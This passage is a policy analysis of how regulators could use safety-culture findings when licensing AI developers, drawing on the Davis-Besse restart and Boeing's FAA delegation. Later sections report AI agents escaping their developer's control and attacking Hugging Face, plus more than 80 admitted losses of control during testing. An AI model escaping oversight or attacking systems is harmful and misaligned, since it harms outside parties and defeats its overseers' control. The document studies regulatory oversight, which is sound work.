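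Gradual change has contributed to a failure in the nuclear industry. British Nuclear Fuels, a state-owned company, began cutting staff and outsourcing work in the mid-1990s and adopted an overcomplicated management structure. Williams told a parliamentary committee that this had created the atmosphere in which people falsified safety data for nuclear fuel, according to the environmental news site edie. No single reorganization explains the failure, so assessors relying on a list of trigger events might have missed the problem.

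Planned assessments and regular visits have to catch what triggers miss. Inspectors at an operating British reactor work through about 30 safety systems every five years, which takes roughly one week a month, according to *Regulation of the Shutdown Defueling and Decommissioning Reactors in the United Kingdom* (Golshan, Rothwell and colleagues, 2016). Shut-down reactors are less dangerous and get four to six visits a year, each lasting three or four days. These inspections check equipment and procedures, but an embedded assessor at an AI developer could follow a similar schedule. Each month, the assessor could read the latest exceptions to testing rules and ask a few randomly chosen testers what happened the last time they wanted a delay. If managers had started refusing delays slightly more often each month, the assessor might see the pattern within half a year, even though no one had resigned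 and no rule had changed.

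## Using a culture finding in a licensing decision

An authority will sometimes have to base a licensing decision on culture evidence that may soon be out of date, however often assessors visit. Two American regulators have done this. In 2004 the NRC let a damaged nuclear plant restart about four months after a survey showed staff in several departments losing confidence. In 2022 the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) renewed Boeing's authority to inspect its own aircraft before the company had finished the improvements the FAA wanted.

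### Davis-Besse

The Davis-Besse plant in Ohio shut down for refuelling on 16 February 2002. On 6 March, employees found a cavity in the steel lid of the reactor vessel. Coolant containing boric acid had leaked through small cracks for a long time and corroded the metal, according to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Confirmatory Order Modifying License* (2004). The operator, FirstEnergy Nuclear Operating Company, blamed managers who had focused on production and done the minimum that regulations required. By 13 March, the company had agreed not to restart the reactor without the commission's approval.

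The NRC drew up a checklist of problems to resolve first. Most items concerned equipment and procedures, but item 4.b was about whether FENOC's efforts to fix its management had worked.

FENOC gathered three kinds of evidence about safety culture at Davis-Besse. Outside consultants from Performance, Safety, and Health Associates studied the plant in February 2003 and reported their findings in April in *Safety Culture Evaluation of the Davis-Besse Nuclear Power Station* (2003). FENOC surveyed its staff in March and November about how safe they felt raising concerns. Managers from all 21 departments met three times that year to rate the culture, giving each attribute a colour from red to green.

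At first FENOC took a simple average of the managers' ratings. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Davis-Besse Nuclear Power Station NRC Special Inspection* (27 February 2004) warns that this could have led to an inappropriate recommendation to restart. Suppose green is worth four points and red one. If 20 departments are green and operations is red, the average is 3.86 out of 4, even though the people who run the reactor have a serious problem. After the inspectors raised this, FENOC switched to judging each attribute on its merits.

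In slides from 1 October 2003, FENOC (2003) described a safety culture that was "Built to Last". The November survey had more negative answers than the March one, especially in operations, plant engineering, maintenance and quality assurance. On 23 November, FENOC still asked for permission to restart. The NRC's inspectors thought the culture had improved overall, but they refused to close item 4.b until they knew why the answers had got worse.

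In December 2003, FENOC set up a team to investigate the "apparent decline". Its contractor interviewed everyone available from five departments in the last week of the year. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) then checked the results with six focus groups and a random quarter of the staff in the four worst-affected departments (*Davis-Besse Nuclear Power Station NRC Special Inspection*, 31 March 2004).

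Both teams found broadly the same causes. Staff had worked long hours and compulsory overtime since the shutdown began, they didn't believe the work schedules, and they found some managers' comments intimidating. The NRC added that managers had rearranged the operating crews after problems in a test, without announcing or explaining the change. Some staff saw the measures to improve the crews' performance as retaliation. But the people the NRC interviewed took safety seriously and said their managers did too, so the NRC closed the item.

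| Evidence | Collected | Age when the NRC approved the restart |
|---|---|---|
| Consultants' evaluation | February 2003 | 12 to 13 months |
| First staff survey | March 2003 | About 12 months |
| Second staff survey | November 2003 | About 4 months |
| NRC follow-up interviews | 12 January to 12 February 2004 | 1 to 2 months |

Without the second survey, the NRC might have approved the restart on evidence from before the decline. The public had less information, because the NRC published its explanation of the decline 23 days after approving the restart. The NRC also said that its earlier inspection was not an independent assessment of the culture. The inspectors had judged FENOC's methods and checked its results, and the agency had no guidelines of its own for most of what they inspected.

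The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Approval to Restart the Davis-Besse Nuclear Power Station* (8 March 2004) came with an order that changed the plant's licence. The plant's operator, FENOC, had to hire outside organizations to assess its safety culture, operations, engineering and handling of known problems by the end of 2004, and then every year for five years. It had to name the assessors 90 days ahead and send the NRC all the results within 45 days of each assessment. The NRC required outsiders because FENOC's own assessments kept missing problems. FENOC declared the plant ready the previous November, but NRC inspectors found further problems in December. FENOC consented to the order and waived its right to a hearing, so it never contested whether the evidence about its culture justified the new conditions.

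The next survey, in October 2004, found deficiencies again, and so did the first outside assessment of the culture under the order. According to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Davis-Besse Nuclear Power Station NRC Special Inspection* (2005), the agency finished inspecting FENOC's response on 19 October 2005. Nuclear Engineering International reports that the NRC reviewed 20 independent assessments and concluded in September 2009 that FENOC had met the order's conditions. The Union of Concerned Scientists (2017) calls Davis-Besse one of the two worst cases at American nuclear plants in two decades. It criticizes the NRC's own internal culture but credits the agency with making many plant owners restore a good safety culture.

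The order worked because the NRC didn't assume that its favourable conclusion would last. The same schedule would give an authority less protection at an AI developer. With yearly assessments and a 45-day reporting delay, the newest evidence is up to 13.5 months old. In the illustrative model of an ageing finding, a finding that old has an 81% chance of being right at the slowest rate of culture change and a 59% chance at the fastest. Because the reactor was off, the NRC could also spend three months finding out why survey answers had got worse, whereas a developer's models would probably keep running while an authority investigated.

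### Boeing's delegated authority

The FAA lets a unit of Boeing employees inspect aircraft and issue certificates on its behalf under an Organization Designation Authorization. On 31 May 2022 the FAA renewed the authorization for three years instead of the five Boeing had requested. David Shepardson of Reuters reported that the FAA would use the three years to verify required improvements, including that employees in the unit could "act without interference by company officials". That improvement is about culture because it concerns what happens when an inspector's judgement conflicts with a manager's wishes. In a letter published by the Senate Commerce Committee (2025), Senator Maria Cantwell quotes the FAA as writing in its 2022 decision that several improvements were still in progress.

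In January 2024, during the second year of the shorter term, a new Alaska Airlines 737 MAX had a mid-air emergency. Reuters' *FAA must address concerns before extending Boeing regulatory program, senator says* describes the harsh criticism of Boeing's quality and safety that followed. The shorter term hadn't prevented the emergency, but it meant the FAA had to reconsider Boeing's authority in 2025 instead of 2027.

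The FAA renewed Boeing's authority to carry out agency tasks for another three years from 1 June 2025, according to AirlineGeeks' *FAA Renews Program Allowing Boeing to Carry Out Agency Tasks* (2025). The renewal was again shorter than the standard five years. Air Freight News' *US FAA extends program allowing Boeing to conduct agency tasks like inspections* quotes the agency as having seen "improvements in most areas", which implies that some areas hadn't improved enough.

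The FAA could act before the term expired. In 2019, after two fatal crashes, it stopped Boeing from issuing the final safety certificates for 737 MAX aircraft, and in 2022 it did the same for the 787 because of production problems. According to an FAA announcement, the agency let Boeing resume this work after months of review and will keep assessing the company's safety culture. The power to take back one task probably gave the FAA more control than the shorter term did, because the agency could respond to a problem with one aircraft without ending the whole arrangement.

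### A licence that expires quickly

An authority that followed the FAA's example could license an AI developer for a year or less and require a recent favourable finding for renewal. The developer would then have to show that it deserved another licence, whereas revoking a five-year licence would require the authority to show that something was wrong. An unclear finding would therefore count against the developer at renewal. The NRC had the same advantage at Davis-Besse, where it could keep the reactor shut down without proving that the culture was bad.

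Each renewal would need a new finding. If assessors take four months to report, the evidence for a one-year licence is four months old when the licence starts and 16 months old when it ends. At the model's fastest rate of culture change, the chance that the finding is right falls from 73% on the licence's first day to 57% on its last. Halving the term would raise the last-day chance only to 63% and double the number of assessments.

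Short licences also create uncertainty for customers. A hospital might hesitate to build its record-keeping around a model whose developer could lose its licence in eight months. Once the hospital depends on the model, refusing to renew the licence would disrupt the hospital. No agency could take over running a developer's models the way the FAA could take over Boeing's inspections, so renewal might become a formality.

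American law would also weaken the deadline. Under the Administrative Procedure Act, a licence for a continuing activity stays in force until the agency decides on a timely renewal application. A developer that applied on time could keep working past the expiry date while the evidence got older.

An authority could avoid both problems by letting only some permissions expire. The developer could continue to serve existing customers, for example, but would need a new finding before it trained a more capable model. A refusal would then hurt the developer but not the people who already depend on its products, so the authority's threat to refuse would be more credible.

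### Counting only adverse findings

A regulator could also count a bad culture finding against a developer without giving credit for a good one. The NRC similarly sends its own culture assessors only to plants whose performance has declined.

There is a case for this if cultures deteriorate more easily than they recover. The table uses the earlier illustrative assumption that they deteriorate five times as fast as they recover.

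| Age of the finding | Chance that a favourable finding is right | Chance that an adverse finding is right |
|---|---|---|
| New | 85% | 85% |
| 3 months | 74% | 85% |
| 12 months | 50% | 84% |
| 24 months | 33% | 84% |

On these assumptions, an authority should stop relying on a favourable finding within months but could rely on an adverse one for years. If cultures recovered as often as they deteriorated, both kinds of finding would go out of date equally fast, and the authority would need another reason to treat them differently.

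Adverse findings must also be accurate. Suppose that 20 of 100 developers have a bad culture, and that assessors judge good and bad cultures correctly 85% of the time. They would give adverse findings to 17 of the 20 developers with a bad culture and 12 of the 80 with a good one, so about 41% of the adverse findings (12 of 29) would be wrong. There are far fewer than 100 frontier developers, but the same reasoning applies to repeated assessments of a few companies.

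The main danger is that developers would stop looking for bad news. FENOC ran the November 2003 survey itself and gave the NRC the detailed results, which helped delay its restart. A company that could only lose from such a survey might not run it, or might ask vaguer questions. Its managers might also hint to staff that they could lose their jobs if the score is low. The authority could reduce this danger by treating a weakness more leniently if the developer reports and fixes it, without giving credit for a high score.

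### Conditions on durable arrangements

Licence conditions can last longer than the findings that prompt them. Suppose assessors find in March that testers are afraid of their manager. By September the manager may have left, and nobody will know whether the finding still holds. But if the authority has required the developer to give testers a channel for reporting concerns to an outside body, it can check in September that the channel works, without assessing the culture again.

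Nuclear and financial regulators already use such conditions. NRC rules set a minimum number of licensed operators for each shift and forbid retaliation against employees who raise safety concerns. Britain's licence condition 36 controls changes to a nuclear operator's staffing. British financial regulators must approve people before they take certain senior posts in banks. The order at Davis-Besse was also such a condition, because it required outside assessments regardless of what the latest one had found.

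For this option, a finding only needs to show which arrangements are weak, not whether the culture as a whole is good. The authority can require basic protections even before the first assessment.

Regulatory approval of safety leaders would be the hardest condition to apply at a company that changes quickly. Dylan Scandinaro headed Preparedness at OpenAI for about five months. If a regulator had taken three months to approve him, OpenAI would have needed a temporary head for more than half as long as he held the job. The regulator could instead let candidates start at once and confirm or remove them later. It would also need to ask about their past decisions, because technical qualifications don't show how someone will respond when a launch date conflicts with a test.

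A condition fails when the developer meets it only on paper. Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026) relays a Politico report that OpenAI signed a binding agreement in 2025, when California cleared its restructuring. The agreement required an internal committee to review the safety and security of each model. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face the following year. The committee may never have reviewed the experimental models involved, or it may have reviewed them and missed the danger. An authority that checked only whether the committee existed would have missed either problem.

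A better condition would let the authority see what happens when people use the arrangement. The authority could require the developer to record every safety objection, along with who decided on it and why, and then read a random sample of the records. This would take staff time, and people might keep their most serious objections off the record. But an empty log at a company with hundreds of testers would be a reason to investigate.

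### Limits on growth or reorganization

A regulator can also set conditions that restrict how fast the organization changes, as British regulators did with British Energy and Starling Bank. Unlike the other options, these limits can help a finding stay valid for longer.

The finding would have to show which parts of the organization shouldn't change, because a blanket freeze could do harm. At Davis-Besse, managers rearranged the crews after problems in a test, so a ban on reorganization might have preserved teams that weren't working well. But staff confidence fell partly because managers hadn't explained the change. Requiring managers to consult the crews first would have addressed that problem without blocking the change.

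A developer would lose money under a limit on growth, particularly if its competitors had none. It would also have an incentive to grow in ways the limit didn't cover. If a company with Anthropic's reported ratio of six agent hours to every employee hour froze its headcount and doubled its agents' hours, total hours worked would rise by 86%. The limit would therefore have to cover what agents are allowed to do.

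A hiring freeze could also make resignations more damaging. If a safety team of 12 lost three people and couldn't replace them, the freeze would leave it weaker than growth would have. An authority could exempt safety jobs, but it would then have to check that people hired as safety engineers weren't doing ordinary product work.

### Evidence about each model instead of culture

Given these difficulties, an authority might prefer to ignore culture and examine each model. Assessors could test whether the model helps people make weapons, whether it attacks computers without permission, and whether the developer's safeguards prevent such behavior. Most of the outside assessments that OpenAI announced in November 2026 focus on such questions. A test result can become outdated too, but it describes a particular version of a model, which stays the same when staff leave or managers change.

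The close equivalent in aviation is the airworthiness certificate, which every aircraft needs. A Boeing employee often decides whether an aircraft qualifies for one. When the FAA lost confidence in Boeing's work on the 737 MAX, it stopped accepting the company's certificates. The FAA used its judgment of the organization to decide who would inspect the product, so it didn't have to choose between judging the two.

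An AI authority could use culture findings in the same way. If the newest finding were favourable and still within its validity period, the authority could accept the developer's own test results and repeat a small sample of the tests. If the finding were adverse or expired, outside assessors would run the most important tests themselves. A wrong finding would lead to too much or too little testing, which is less serious than wrongly closing a company or leaving it unsupervised. The authority would need enough skilled testers to take over, and METR's difficulty in hiring researchers suggests that such testers would be hard to find.

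Testing each model before release would also come too late for some dangers. The agents that attacked Hugging Face ran on experimental models in OpenAI's research environment, before there was any release to approve. An authority that left culture out of its decision would still need evidence about how carefully people run such experiments, who watches them and what happens when someone asks to stop, which is much of the information a culture assessment would collect.

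### The fairness objection

A developer could argue that it is unfair to lose a licence because of opinions that assessors collected from employees a year ago. Some of those employees may have left, others may have had a grudge, and a different team of assessors might have reached another conclusion. This is a strong objection, because if 41% of adverse findings could be wrong, as in the earlier illustration, no authority should close a company based on one finding alone.

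An authority can make this kind of mistake much less likely by requiring two independent teams to both reach an adverse finding. In the same illustration, about two of the 16 companies that received an adverse finding would then have a good culture, compared with 12 of 29 when a single team decides. However, the assessors would miss between five and six of the 20 bad cultures instead of three. That may be acceptable when revoking a licence, but not when deciding whether to send in more testers.

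The companies could also reply before the regulator acted. Under the Administrative Procedure Act, an American agency must normally give a licence holder written notice and a chance to correct the problem before it withdraws a licence, except in cases of wilful violations or threats to public safety. Davis-Besse shows how a reply can work. FENOC investigated its own survey, the NRC interviewed staff separately, and within about three months they broadly agreed on what had happened. Their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because the NRC's team had read FENOC's conclusions and set out to confirm or reject them. The NRC's interviews still added to FENOC's findings. FENOC's team had listed working hours as a problem, while the NRC identified fatigue, which might not go away when the hours got shorter.

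The authority could deal with old evidence by giving the developer a right to a new assessment within, say, 60 days. A company that had replaced a bad manager could then prove it. The same rule should apply to favourable findings, because a developer that objects to an adverse finding from last year can't reasonably ask the authority to rely on a favourable one of the same age.

Punishment is separate from licensing. When the NRC allowed Davis-Besse to restart, a federal investigation into possible wrongdoing at the plant was still under way. Nuclear Engineering International reports that the company paid $28 million in fines under a later settlement with the Department of Justice. Investigators could use old evidence because they were examining past conduct, but the NRC needed newer evidence to judge whether the plant would be safe in future.

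### What present rules offer

None of the current rules that come closest to these options makes a developer's permission to operate depend on a culture finding. The most detailed provisions are in the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which dates from July 2025. Developers that sign its chapter on safety and security promise to promote a healthy risk culture. The code's examples of what this looks like include:

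- leaders who explain the company's safety framework to staff;
- incentives that discourage excessive risk-taking, and enough independence for the people who assess risks;
- anonymous surveys in which staff say they are comfortable raising concerns;
- internal reporting channels that staff use and managers act on.

Most of these are durable arrangements or evidence that such arrangements work. The survey is the closest thing to a culture finding, but the code doesn't say how recent it must be, so a company that surveyed its staff and then doubled in size could still point to the result. Signing the code is voluntary, although a company that doesn't sign must show in some other way that it complies with the EU's AI Act.

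Yearly audits begin in Illinois in 2028. An auditor could use them to collect evidence about culture and compare it from year to year, though at a company growing as fast as Anthropic, most of the staff would be new each time.

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump and six technology companies signed on 29 September 2026, covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. Each of these could be a useful licence condition. But the accord is voluntary and has no legal force, so a company that weakened its board committee would risk little more than embarrassment.

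### California's suit against OpenAI

California, which has no licence to revoke, is trying to use a claim about OpenAI's culture in court. Its attorney general, Rob Bonta, served the company with a subpoena in late September 2026 (California Attorney General's Office, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026) and sued it in San Francisco Superior Court on 16 November. His office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* calls the Hugging Face attack the "predictable result" of a culture that puts growth and rapid development ahead of safety and accountability.

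In its complaint, the state infers this culture from what OpenAI did. It alleges that OpenAI broke its internal policies, continued testing despite evidence that its safeguards were too weak, and ignored or missed signs that agents had already escaped. It also says that OpenAI admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, and answered the state's subpoenas mostly with public information and redacted messages.

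None of this proves that the culture is bad. Ignoring the signs of escape would be strong evidence that employees gave safety too little weight, but if they missed the signs, the cause might be poor monitoring software. The 80 incidents are also hard to interpret without knowing how many tests OpenAI ran and how carefully it looked for failures. Bonta called the attack "only one of 80 known incidents", but International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) points out that these are losses of control that OpenAI reported itself, not 80 confirmed cyberattacks.

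OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri said California's suit appears to single out the company over a problem that every major AI lab has identified. In the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), he says OpenAI has strengthened its safeguards since the attack and published detailed technical and independent reports. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) adds that the company has promised more isolated testing environments and faster intervention when models misbehave. If other developers with different cultures lose control of their agents just as often, culture would be a poor explanation for OpenAI's incidents, though that wouldn't excuse a company for breaking its own rules.

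The state may not need to prove anything about culture to win. It claims that OpenAI engaged in unfair or fraudulent business practices and created a public nuisance. A judge could find that OpenAI misled the public about its safeguards without deciding why it did so. As under NRC procedure, the statement about culture only helps to explain the failures. It could still matter, because it would give the state's lawyers a reason to seek internal messages about rushed tests and overruled objections. Outside assessors at OpenAI have found such messages hard to get.

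The age of that evidence would matter for only some of the remedies. California wants OpenAI to pay $2,500 for each violation and give up any profits from the alleged misconduct, and for those remedies, messages from July 2026 would be as useful in three years as they are now. California also wants a court order that changes how OpenAI works. By the time a judge considered such an order, most of the people who ran the July tests might have left, and the judge would need to know how their successors run tests.

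No court had ruled on either claim when the suit was reported in November. In the latest development, Bonta repeated the accusation in his newsletter on 22 November, according to Reuters' *California AG Bonta filed lawsuit against OpenAI over model security, public safety*.
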